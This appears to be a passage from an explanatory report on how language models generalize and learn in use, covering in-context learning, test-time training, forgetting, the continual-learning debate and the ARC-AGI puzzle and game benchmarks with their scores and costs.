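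On one benchmark, the untrained model's median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it was more thorough in meeting every requirement and checking that existing functions still worked. The researchers call this "a way of finishing work". They work for Surge AI, which produced the training tasks. The transfer is near, because all the tasks involved programming. But the researchers also cite an earlier experiment of their own in which training on office work, with no programming tasks, raised a programming score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

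Careful work habits help in many domains, but they don't replace methods specific to one kind of problem. In the knights-and-knaves experiment, the model reached 98% after practising those problems but only 30% after practising mathematics, which suggests that reasoning isn't a single skill. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested five components of reasoning separately: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Reinforcement learning on mathematics kept these more evenly balanced than supervised training did, but neither method carried over strongly to tasks that need little reasoning.

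More computation does not make the effects on other domains much easier to control. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of their training runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice as much computation. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning, which the extra mathematics training affected only indirectly.

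## Learning a new task while in use

Training in one domain can change a model's abilities in others, but training happens before anyone uses the model. A user's task may depend on information the training data didn't contain, such as how a particular company files its invoices. The model then has to learn that information while in use.

### Two loops of learning

*Meta-learning* means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The *outer loop* presents one task after another and adjusts the weights so that the system makes better use of each task's examples. In the *inner loop*, the system adapts to a single task using what it observes. In the example of the boxes of switches, the outer loop would run through millions of boxes with different wiring, and the inner loop would start afresh with each box.

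The inner loop doesn't have to change any weights. In *in-context learning*, the examples stay in the model's input, and the model uses them to calculate its next output. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, using rules simple enough to check exactly. Each rule multiplies 20 input numbers by their own hidden multipliers and adds up the results. For example, with two input numbers and the multipliers 3 and −1, (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −1. A learner that has seen both examples can work out that (2, 1) gives 5.

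They trained a small transformer from random weights, without any text:

1. Draw 20 random multipliers.
2. Generate random inputs and calculate the correct output for each.
3. Have the network predict each output from the examples before it.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors, then draw new multipliers.

After the outer loop had covered 32 million rules, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the network on new ones. They compared it with *least squares*, the standard way to fit such a rule, which finds the exact answer once it has 20 examples. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

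The network could not have done this by reusing a similar rule from training, because even the best match among the 32 million training rules would have given an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 different rules did almost as well, although the best match among those would have given an error of about 0.5.

The network's assumptions also came from its training. Another copy, trained on rules with only three non-zero multipliers, learned new rules of that kind from fewer examples than least squares needs. The original network, however, became less accurate when the numbers in a question were more than about twice as large as usual, which would not affect least squares.

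### Learning by experiment

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) applied the same idea to an agent that had to act. The team trained the agent, called AdA, in a simulated 3D world where objects can react with each other. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube. The agent received a goal but often could not see all the rules, so it had to try things out.

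Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returned to its starting state, but AdA kept its memory of earlier attempts. In one task, it first tried different combinations of objects, then repeated the combination that worked and got faster at it. Its weights stayed fixed throughout the test.

AdA scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks that were not in its training. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. But its training had lasted 100 billion steps, which would take a person at least a century to play through at normal speed. The human players reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores.

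AdA learned new tasks best when they resembled its training tasks. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, and such situations were extremely rare in its training. Training on a larger and more varied pool of tasks improved its results on new ones, especially with a larger network.

### How a fixed network can learn

Researchers have three main explanations of in-context learning. The first attributes it to certain *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in the input to the current one. An *induction head* finds an earlier place where the current word appeared and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Varga" once, the next "Captain" makes "Varga" more likely. According to *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), this takes two heads,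 one to match the earlier pattern and another to copy what came next.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models depend on induction heads. With these heads switched off, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to use the sequence.

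A second explanation treats in-context learning as *Bayesian inference*, in which each new example changes the probabilities of the possible tasks. Suppose the input contains the example "3 → 6", and the task could be either doubling or adding three. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, they still do, and the answer for 10 could be 20 or 13. A second example, "5 → 10", rules out adding three. In general:

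probability of an answer = sum over possible tasks of (probability of the task, given the examples) × (probability of the answer under that task)

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggest that language models acquire this ability because most documents stick to a subject. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and it can infer the task behind a list of examples in the same way. In their experiments on artificial text, an older type of network without attention heads also learned in context, so induction heads can't be the only way to do it.

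This account also explains why the range of possible tasks matters. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an upper limit of log(N) ÷ τ on the error, where N is the number of component models that could have produced the data and τ is the length of the input. The formula for the box of switches likewise divides the logarithm of the number of candidate rules by the number of examples.

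The third explanation is that the network carries out a kind of training inside its own calculations. Ordinary training works by *gradient descent*, a series of small steps against the gradient. If the multipliers start at zero, one such step on the examples x₁, x₂ and so on, with outputs y₁, y₂ and so on, leads to this prediction for a new input x:

prediction = η × [y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + …]

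The step size η and the dot mean the same as in the formula for transfer. With the two-number example and η = 1, the prediction for (2, 1) is 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is correct. A simple form of attention can do this calculation, because it compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one.

However, one step is rarely enough. Garg and colleagues tested a method equivalent to a single step, apart from the step's size, and it did far worse than their transformer. Several layers could carry out several steps, and *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites proofs that suitably designed transformers can implement gradient-based learning. These proofs show what is possible, but a particular language model may work differently.

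The explanations are compatible because the Bayesian account describes which answer the examples justify, while the other two describe how a network might calculate it. For Garg and colleagues' random rules, least squares gives the Bayesian answer, and gradient descent approaches it after enough steps.

### Changing the weights during the task

*Test-time training* does change the weights. For a puzzle with three worked examples and one question, it usually works like this:

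1. Make a temporary copy of the model.
2. Turn the worked examples into practice questions by hiding the answer to one and using the other two as examples. Do the same for each of the three, and add variations, such as the whole puzzle with its colours swapped.
3. Train the copy briefly on these practice questions.
4. Use the copy to answer the real question.
5. Discard the copy and return to the original weights for the next puzzle.

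This method helped one team solve 53.5% of the grid puzzles in a 2024 competition, according to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. The method needs far more calculation than just reading three examples, and the copy can learn a pattern that holds in all three only by coincidence.

A related method keeps the new weights. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) used it in *SIEVE* to train a model to apply a shop's 30 discount rules without reading them each time. A program took the rules and three sample questions, wrote thousands of new shopping baskets, and worked out which rules applied to each. The model priced each basket with the relevant rules in its prompt, and they trained a copy of the model to give the same answers without the rules. With up to 16,000 practice questions, the copy roughly matched or beat the original model reading the rules.

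Here, extra computation replaced examples that a person would otherwise have had to write, but it could not have supplied a rule the shop had left out.

### Notes, rules and scripts

An agent can also store what it learns outside the model. Suppose an office agent books meeting rooms. On its first attempt, the booking site rejects "3 pm", so the agent writes a note to enter "15:00". After a complaint, it adds a rule to check with the receptionist before booking the largest room. It then writes a short script that fills in the form. The next day, the harness puts the notes into the model's input, and the agent can run the script instead of working out the steps again.

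The model's weights never change, so learning to book rooms can't make it worse at French. *DYNA* (2026) uses this advantage by storing new facts as a network of links outside the model. But the agent has to record the right thing, find it again and apply it correctly, and the last step depends on in-context learning.

| | Main cost | How long the learning lasts | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
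| In-context learning | Processing the examples again in each new session | Until the input is cleared | The model overlooks or misapplies something in a long input |
| Test-time training | A short training run before the answer | Usually one task, unless someone saves the weights | The model learns a coincidence, or loses other skills if the weights are kept |
| External memory | Writing, storing, finding and rereading notes | Until someone deletes or replaces the notes | A note leaves out something important, goes out of date or repeats a mistake |

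### One grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to test whether a language model could learn to translate using only a grammar book, a word list and a set of translated sentences. For comparison, Tanzer learned from the same materials. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* reports that he spent more than ten hours reading the grammar and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, looking things up as he went.

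The test uses chrF, a score out of 100 for how closely the letter sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of the original models scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, while Tanzer scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later scored 59.1. The test has only 50 short sentences in each direction.

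A grammar book contains explanations and translated examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two and gave them to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used a version of the score that also counts matching words.

| Material in the input | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
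| Translated examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The rest of the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but gave almost all the benefit. When translating into Kalamang, Gemini scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to the book's extra vocabulary. The explanations alone gave better results than no material, but worse results than a plain word list. The researchers also trained a small translation model on the book's examples for an hour. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse than Gemini into English.

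Shaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers. Translated sentences helped most. The grammar alone helped, but not enough.

Models can, however, use grammatical rules in simpler conditions. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages, gave models the complete rules and vocabulary, and asked for translations without any example sentences. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language might need. Changing the word order made almost no difference. The most common mistakes involved vocabulary, such as choosing the wrong word or inventing one. Petty and colleagues also found that overlap scores like chrF make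 translations look considerably better than they are.

An outer loop can teach a model to use reference materials better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 languages and language varieties, with dictionary entries, example sentences and sometimes grammar passages in the input. They then tested it on Kalamang and four other languages not included in this training.

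| Average score into the five languages | With materials | Without materials |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 11.9 |

Reinforcement learning helped only when the model had materials to consult, so the model had learned how to use the materials but had not learned the five languages. Supervised fine-tuning worked better on the training languages but made the model worse than before on four of the five new ones. Translations were still poor even with the better method, and grammar passages again helped least.

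### Why models don't simply keep training

If a model can learn from a task, its developers could let it update its weights after every job. One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data damages what a network learned earlier. Researchers first described it in the late 1980s. *Thomson* (2026) notes that large models tend to lose particular abilities gradually and rarely collapse suddenly. Gradual loss is harder to detect.

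An average score can hide this kind of loss. Suppose new training increases a model's prediction error on history texts by 0.2 and reduces it on computer code by 0.3. The average error falls, although the model has become worse at history. *Replay on Demand* (2026) therefore counts only the increases. If the two subjects have equal weight, the forgetting is half of 0.2, or 0.1.

A lower score doesn't always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) explains that a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples can sometimes restore the ability. A test at a single moment can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or just stopped using it.

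Some of the damage is very localised. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, which it uses to calculate how likely that word is to come next. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that forgetting was concentrated in the lists for words that rarely appeared in the new data. For instance, training only on Korean gives a model few examples of when to use English words. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of the eight set-ups tested. Training was unstable in the other. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion weights. In one model trained on Korean, combining this change with *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new data, removed 79.8% of the forgetting.

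These methods reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it. Repairing the affected lists after training recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost, so developers have to prevent the damage during training.

### The argument over continual learning

*Continual learning* means accumulating skills over a long series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI systems can't yet replace most office workers mainly because they lack it. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten. His human editors had started with less and become very good, because they noticed small things and remembered them.

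Patel compares the way people instruct models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone this way. Patel saw a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which periodically replaces its record of a session with a summary. It sometimes undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

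Others think existing methods will achieve a lot. Patel quotes the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, who argued that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years. Patel estimated that less than a quarter of office jobs would disappear in that case. In his reply to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical about progress. In his experience, once he has worked out how to make an AI system do something, the problem is solved for good, since he has done the learning and the model only needs the resulting instructions.

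Patel returned to the subject in an essay reproduced as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He pointed out that AI companies were paying to train their models in skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that this would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job. That doesn't quite follow, because a developer can train one model to use Excel and then run thousands of copies, which may be cheaper than having each copy learn it separately.

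The two sides disagree mainly about how much of a job can be written down. A note can record a date format, but it may not capture an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. The Kalamang results suggest that examples can preserve some of what explanations miss. Patel noticed that a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote several of its paragraphs, but that the improvement disappeared when the session ended. An agent could save the rewritten paragraphs and reread them in the next session. But six months of corrections would make a very long input, and GPT-5's trouble with large grammars shows that a model given all the necessary information may still not use it correctly.

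Patel's evidence comes from his own work with models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could learn his preferences in six months as well as a human editor would. A model that learns within a session already has some general ability, even if it remembers nothing the next day. But unless notes or updated weights carry its progress forward, it has to start again each session and can't master work that takes longer than one session to learn.

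## Puzzles with unseen rules and the price of solving them

Two systems can reach the same score after very different amounts of help and practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The definition uses four terms:

- *Scope* is the range of tasks under comparison, such as board games or everything that people can learn to do.
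- *Priors* are the assumptions and knowledge a system starts with, including any rules its designers wrote into it.
- *Experience* is the data and practice it then gets.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the situations it has to handle differ from the ones it has practised.

Without some additional weights, the formula is:

intelligence = average, over the tasks in the scope, of generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

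A system therefore rates highly if it copes with very new situations after little preparation. Chollet bases these quantities on program lengths, so nobody can calculate them exactly, as with Kolmogorov complexity. The formula does not include calculation speed, and Chollet discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately.

Chollet argues that unlimited data or unlimited priors let developers "buy" as much skill as they like. Suppose two programs face the box with ten switches and a lamp, and the lamp follows a conjunction. The first program tries all 1,024 settings and stores the results in a table. The second assumes that the rule is a conjunction, starts from a setting that lights the lamp and flips each switch in turn, which takes 11 observations. Both programs now predict the lamp perfectly, so a test of skill can't distinguish them, even though the second has never seen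 1,013 of the settings. If someone rewires the box to follow a different conjunction, the first program needs another 1,024 observations, while the second needs another 11 if it is given a new setting that lights the lamp.

The first program's skill came from data. An engineer could also have opened the box and copied its wiring into the program, which would then score perfectly without observations or learning. The second program's assumption is a prior too. It gives the program an advantage only on boxes that follow a conjunction, and it fails on others.

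Among people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other subjects. Chollet points out that this reasoning doesn't work for a chess program, because much of the intelligence behind its play may have come from its programmers.

### A few examples and a new grid

Chollet's practical test is a collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, there are ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts at each answer. An attempt counts only if every cell is right.

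In this invented puzzle, R, G and B are red, green and blue cells, and the dots are empty cells.

| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | R · · | · · · | · G · | · · · | B · G |
| Middle row | · · · | · · · | · R · | · G · | · · R |
| Bottom row | · · B | R · B | · · · | · R · | R · · |

The first example suggests that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. In the second, the green cell stops above the red one, so the rule is probably that cells fall until they reach the bottom or land on another cell. In the new grid, the blue cell falls one row and lands on the red cell below it, and the green and red cells on the right fall one row. The answer is an empty top row, then B · G, then R · R.

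Each puzzle has a different rule. The rules use only concepts that children acquire very early, such as objects, simple arithmetic and basic geometry, so that people and machines can start with similar prior knowledge. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. Vahdati and colleagues report that workers recruited online solved an average of 77% of a public set.

### From brute force to $4,500 a puzzle

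A program can guess the rule and check whether it reproduces the examples. Guessing the answer itself is hopeless, because even a grid of three rows and three columns can be coloured in a billion ways. The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, searched for rules by brute force. It tried combinations of operations that people had written in advance, such as rotating a grid, and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. As in chess, a thousandfold speed-up extends such a search only slightly, by one or two operations if there are 100 to choose from.

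Test-time training on each puzzle's examples raised the score to 53.5% in the 2024 contest. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a later test made of interactive games, reports both results. It gives no cost per puzzle for either entry, but contest entries have to run on limited hardware.

OpenAI took a much more expensive approach. In December 2024, an early version of its reasoning model o3 scored about 88% on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $4,500 per puzzle, according to Vahdati and colleagues. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of this 390-fold fall in cost to the system doing less work in parallel, so faster chips were not the main reason.

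Some of the extra calculation was unnecessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is designed to reason for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

### Paying for higher scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules or steps, and some contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People take about five minutes on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. At least two people solved each puzzle, but the average participant solved only about 60% of them. The 100% human score often shown beside AI results is therefore a group's combined result.

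ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per puzzle because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence. At first, better scores on ARC-AGI-2 cost far more. Chollet and colleagues report that a harness from the company Poetiq that repeatedly checked and revised solutions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 percentage points and its cost 38-fold. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that outscored GPT-5.2 Pro, also at a higher cost. By mid-2026, *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reported higher scores at lower cost, including one from the company Imbue.

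| System | Period | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | Late 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Early 2026 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | Early 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Early 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Hourglass, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mid-2026, public puzzles | 87.8% | $3.98 |
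| Imbue's system, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mid-2026, public puzzles | 95.1% | $8.71 |

The last two scores are less secure than the others because the models may have seen the public puzzles during training.

These prices cover the calculation a system does while solving a puzzle. They leave out earlier preparation, which may have taken years and been expensive even if the run is very cheap. They therefore don't measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, because his formula counts what the system started with and how much it practised.

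ARC Prize's contest holds the cost of the final run roughly constant. Entries can't use the internet, so they can't call on commercial models such as GPT or Claude. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that an ARC-AGI-2 entry has 12 hours on four L4 graphics chips to solve 240 hidden puzzles, an average of 12 minutes on one chip per puzzle.

The best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private puzzles under these limits. In the results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Because the limits were the same, faster hardware can't explain the improvement, and the winning entry probably cost roughly as much to run as the 2025 winner, about $0.20 per puzzle.

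Better programs and better models can solve more of these puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses a separate set of hidden puzzles. Several agents, all running the same open language model, independently wrote and tested programs for each puzzle. Another step then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry still searched for a program, as in 2020, but a model that had learned to write code proposed the candidates. The contest budget does not include the computation used to train that model.

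Letting a model reason for longer can also raise its score. Nguyen and Trinh cite ARC Prize's tests of another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 22.8% at a low reasoning setting and 42.4% at a very high one. The very high setting cost $0.45 per puzzle.

### Solving puzzles with very little

Some much smaller systems solve fewer puzzles but give clearer evidence about learning. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has no earlier training and starts each puzzle with only 76,000 random weights. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, much as Solomonoff's method favours short programs. It solves 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on one ordinary graphics card. On ARC-AGI-2, it solves about 4%.

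In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that trains from scratch in an hour and a half. The whole run cost 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public puzzles. The same approach solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. After 100,000 passes through its training data, a network in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) showed a similar gap, scoring 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

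Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, where it had to run within the contest's limits. It scored well above the previous year's winning model and was about a fiftieth of that model's size.

AlexNot has no neural network. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it searches for programs that describe the examples briefly and accurately, with pattern detectors to suggest where to look. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. This is less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost, although NVARC's score comes from hidden puzzles. An entry that combined the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

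A small or cheap system can still have been prepared for the puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) points out that small networks trained on ARC puzzles encode the benchmark's style in their weights. AlexNot's pattern detectors are priors, because people built them around the basic concepts that the puzzles use. CompressARC gets less help from either training on puzzles or built-in concepts. By Chollet's definition, its 20% score may therefore be better evidence of learning than a much higher score from a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles.

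### Learning or preparation?

ARC Prize doubts that high scores on its first two tests reflect learning alone. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers but didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the benchmark does. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data. This doesn't show that the training data included the hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize (2025) acknowledges that it doesn't know how much the ARC data helped.

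A developer can also prepare a model for puzzles that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, if necessary until there are millions of puzzles.

If the practice puzzles cover the possible rules densely enough, most hidden puzzles will resemble one the model has already solved, and it will have little left to learn. In Chollet's terms, the developer has increased the model's experience and reduced the generalization difficulty of the test.

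Developers make practice puzzles on a large scale. According to Nguyen and Trinh, NVARC's network trained on 3.26 million samples from about 105,000 puzzles, about 90% of which were synthetic. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a puzzle generator and a checker for each of 609 official training puzzles. People had to correct its work on only 19 of them.

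Hidden test sets rule out memorising the answers, the simplest form of preparation. The private set is the best protected, since ARC Prize has shown the "semi-private" puzzles to commercial models while testing them. But secrecy is a weaker answer to the argument about practice, because the hidden puzzles follow the same design as the public ones.

Small offline systems are a better reply. CompressARC had no practice puzzles, so practice can't explain its score. Offline entries also can't get help from a larger model during the test. But the best offline entries' scores are harder to interpret than CompressARC's, because a downloaded model may have been trained on many ARC-style puzzles before its release.

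Nguyen and Trinh tested the value of practice puzzles by generating 95,993 of them from 12,000 rules and using them to train NVARC's network further. None of the resulting versions did better than one trained on 1,920 records of real puzzles. The synthetic puzzles differed from the real ones in several ways. For example, the "before" and "after" grids had the same dimensions in only 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public test puzzles. A large supply of practice puzzles is evidently not enough if they don't resemble the test. But this result doesn't refute ARC Prize's argument, because NVARC's network had already trained on many other synthetic puzzles.

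The high scores probably reflect both learning and preparation. A solver still has to work out which rule fits the examples, and it can't do that for a new grid by recalling a stored answer. But practice may have supplied most of the ideas it needs, so that it only has to choose and combine them. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the puzzles are a very specific kind of problem, since each has a single correct answer and the solver has to find the simplest rule. Chollet himself has called ARC-AGI "not an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

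ARC Prize has responded by changing the tests. ARC-AGI-3 uses games whose goals the player has to discover, and the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Developers may find it harder to mass-produce practice for such tasks. The answers may also be harder to mark, because an ARC puzzle has one correct grid, while a good new idea may be one the test's writers had not thought of.

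## Games without instructions

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come with worked examples. Each test in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a small video game without instructions. Players have to find out what the buttons do, what the rules are and how to win by trying things out.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some of seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The picture changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest.

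### What a player has to work out

In an invented example, the screen shows a blue square, an orange ring, a white cell behind an orange wall, and a grey bar along the top. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that such games require:

- *Exploration* means acting to get information. The player presses each key and finds that four of them move the square, that every move shortens the bar, and that the square turns orange when it touches the ring.
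- *Modelling* means turning these observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Perhaps an orange square can pass through an orange wall, and perhaps the level starts again when the bar runs out.
- *Goal-setting* means deciding what to aim for. The white cell is the only one of its colour and is hard to reach, so getting there is a sensible guess.
- *Planning and execution* means finding a route to the ring, through the wall and on to the white cell before the bar runs out, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens.

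The first level of each game serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers again used only basic concepts and left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They also checked whether one program could solve two games in no more than half the length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

To rule out success by blind speed, ARC Prize also required that a program pressing random buttons for a million steps fail every level after the tutorial. ARC Prize built its game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second, so this check takes about 17 minutes. It also set a limit of one win in 10,000 tries for a random player on any level. A random player's chance of winning the first level of the public game ls20 is 1 in 355, which exceeds the limit, but ARC Prize tolerates lucky wins on tutorial levels.

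Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore applies to the group as a whole, as with ARC-AGI-2. A typical attempt took seven to eight minutes.

### Counting moves

The score compares the number of moves a machine makes with a human baseline:

level score = (human moves ÷ machine moves)²

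The baseline is the median number of moves among people who finished the level the first time they played the game. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice, and so on up to five times for the last.

Suppose the baseline is 10 moves for each of five levels, and a machine solves the first three in 10, 20 and 40 moves:

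| Level | Moves | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | Unsolved | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Unsolved | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the machine scores 1.6875 ÷ 15 = 11.25% for the game. If it had solved all five levels in 20 moves each, it would have scored 25%. The overall result is the average across games. (A machine that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, but the bonus can't make up for unsolved levels.)

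Brute force scores almost nothing under this formula. If a random player wins one try in 10,000 and each try takes 50 moves, it needs about half a million moves for a level that a person might finish in 50. It would earn a hundred-millionth of the credit for that level. In practice it would earn none, because official tests stop a model once it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level.

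Reasoning and running code don't count as moves, so a system can calculate for an hour before it presses a key without lowering its score. The test therefore measures how efficiently a system uses experience, not how much it computes. The score also doesn't account for practice before the test, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include.

### From 0.5% to 100%

At launch, no leading model scored more than 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In May, ARC Prize researchers reviewed 160 recordings of games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the models' scores as 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, and announces a new standard prompt that explicitly invites models to pass notes to their next turn. ARC Prize did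 not retest the six earlier models with this prompt because it would have cost about $40,000, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

Since September, ARC Prize has reported results with two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

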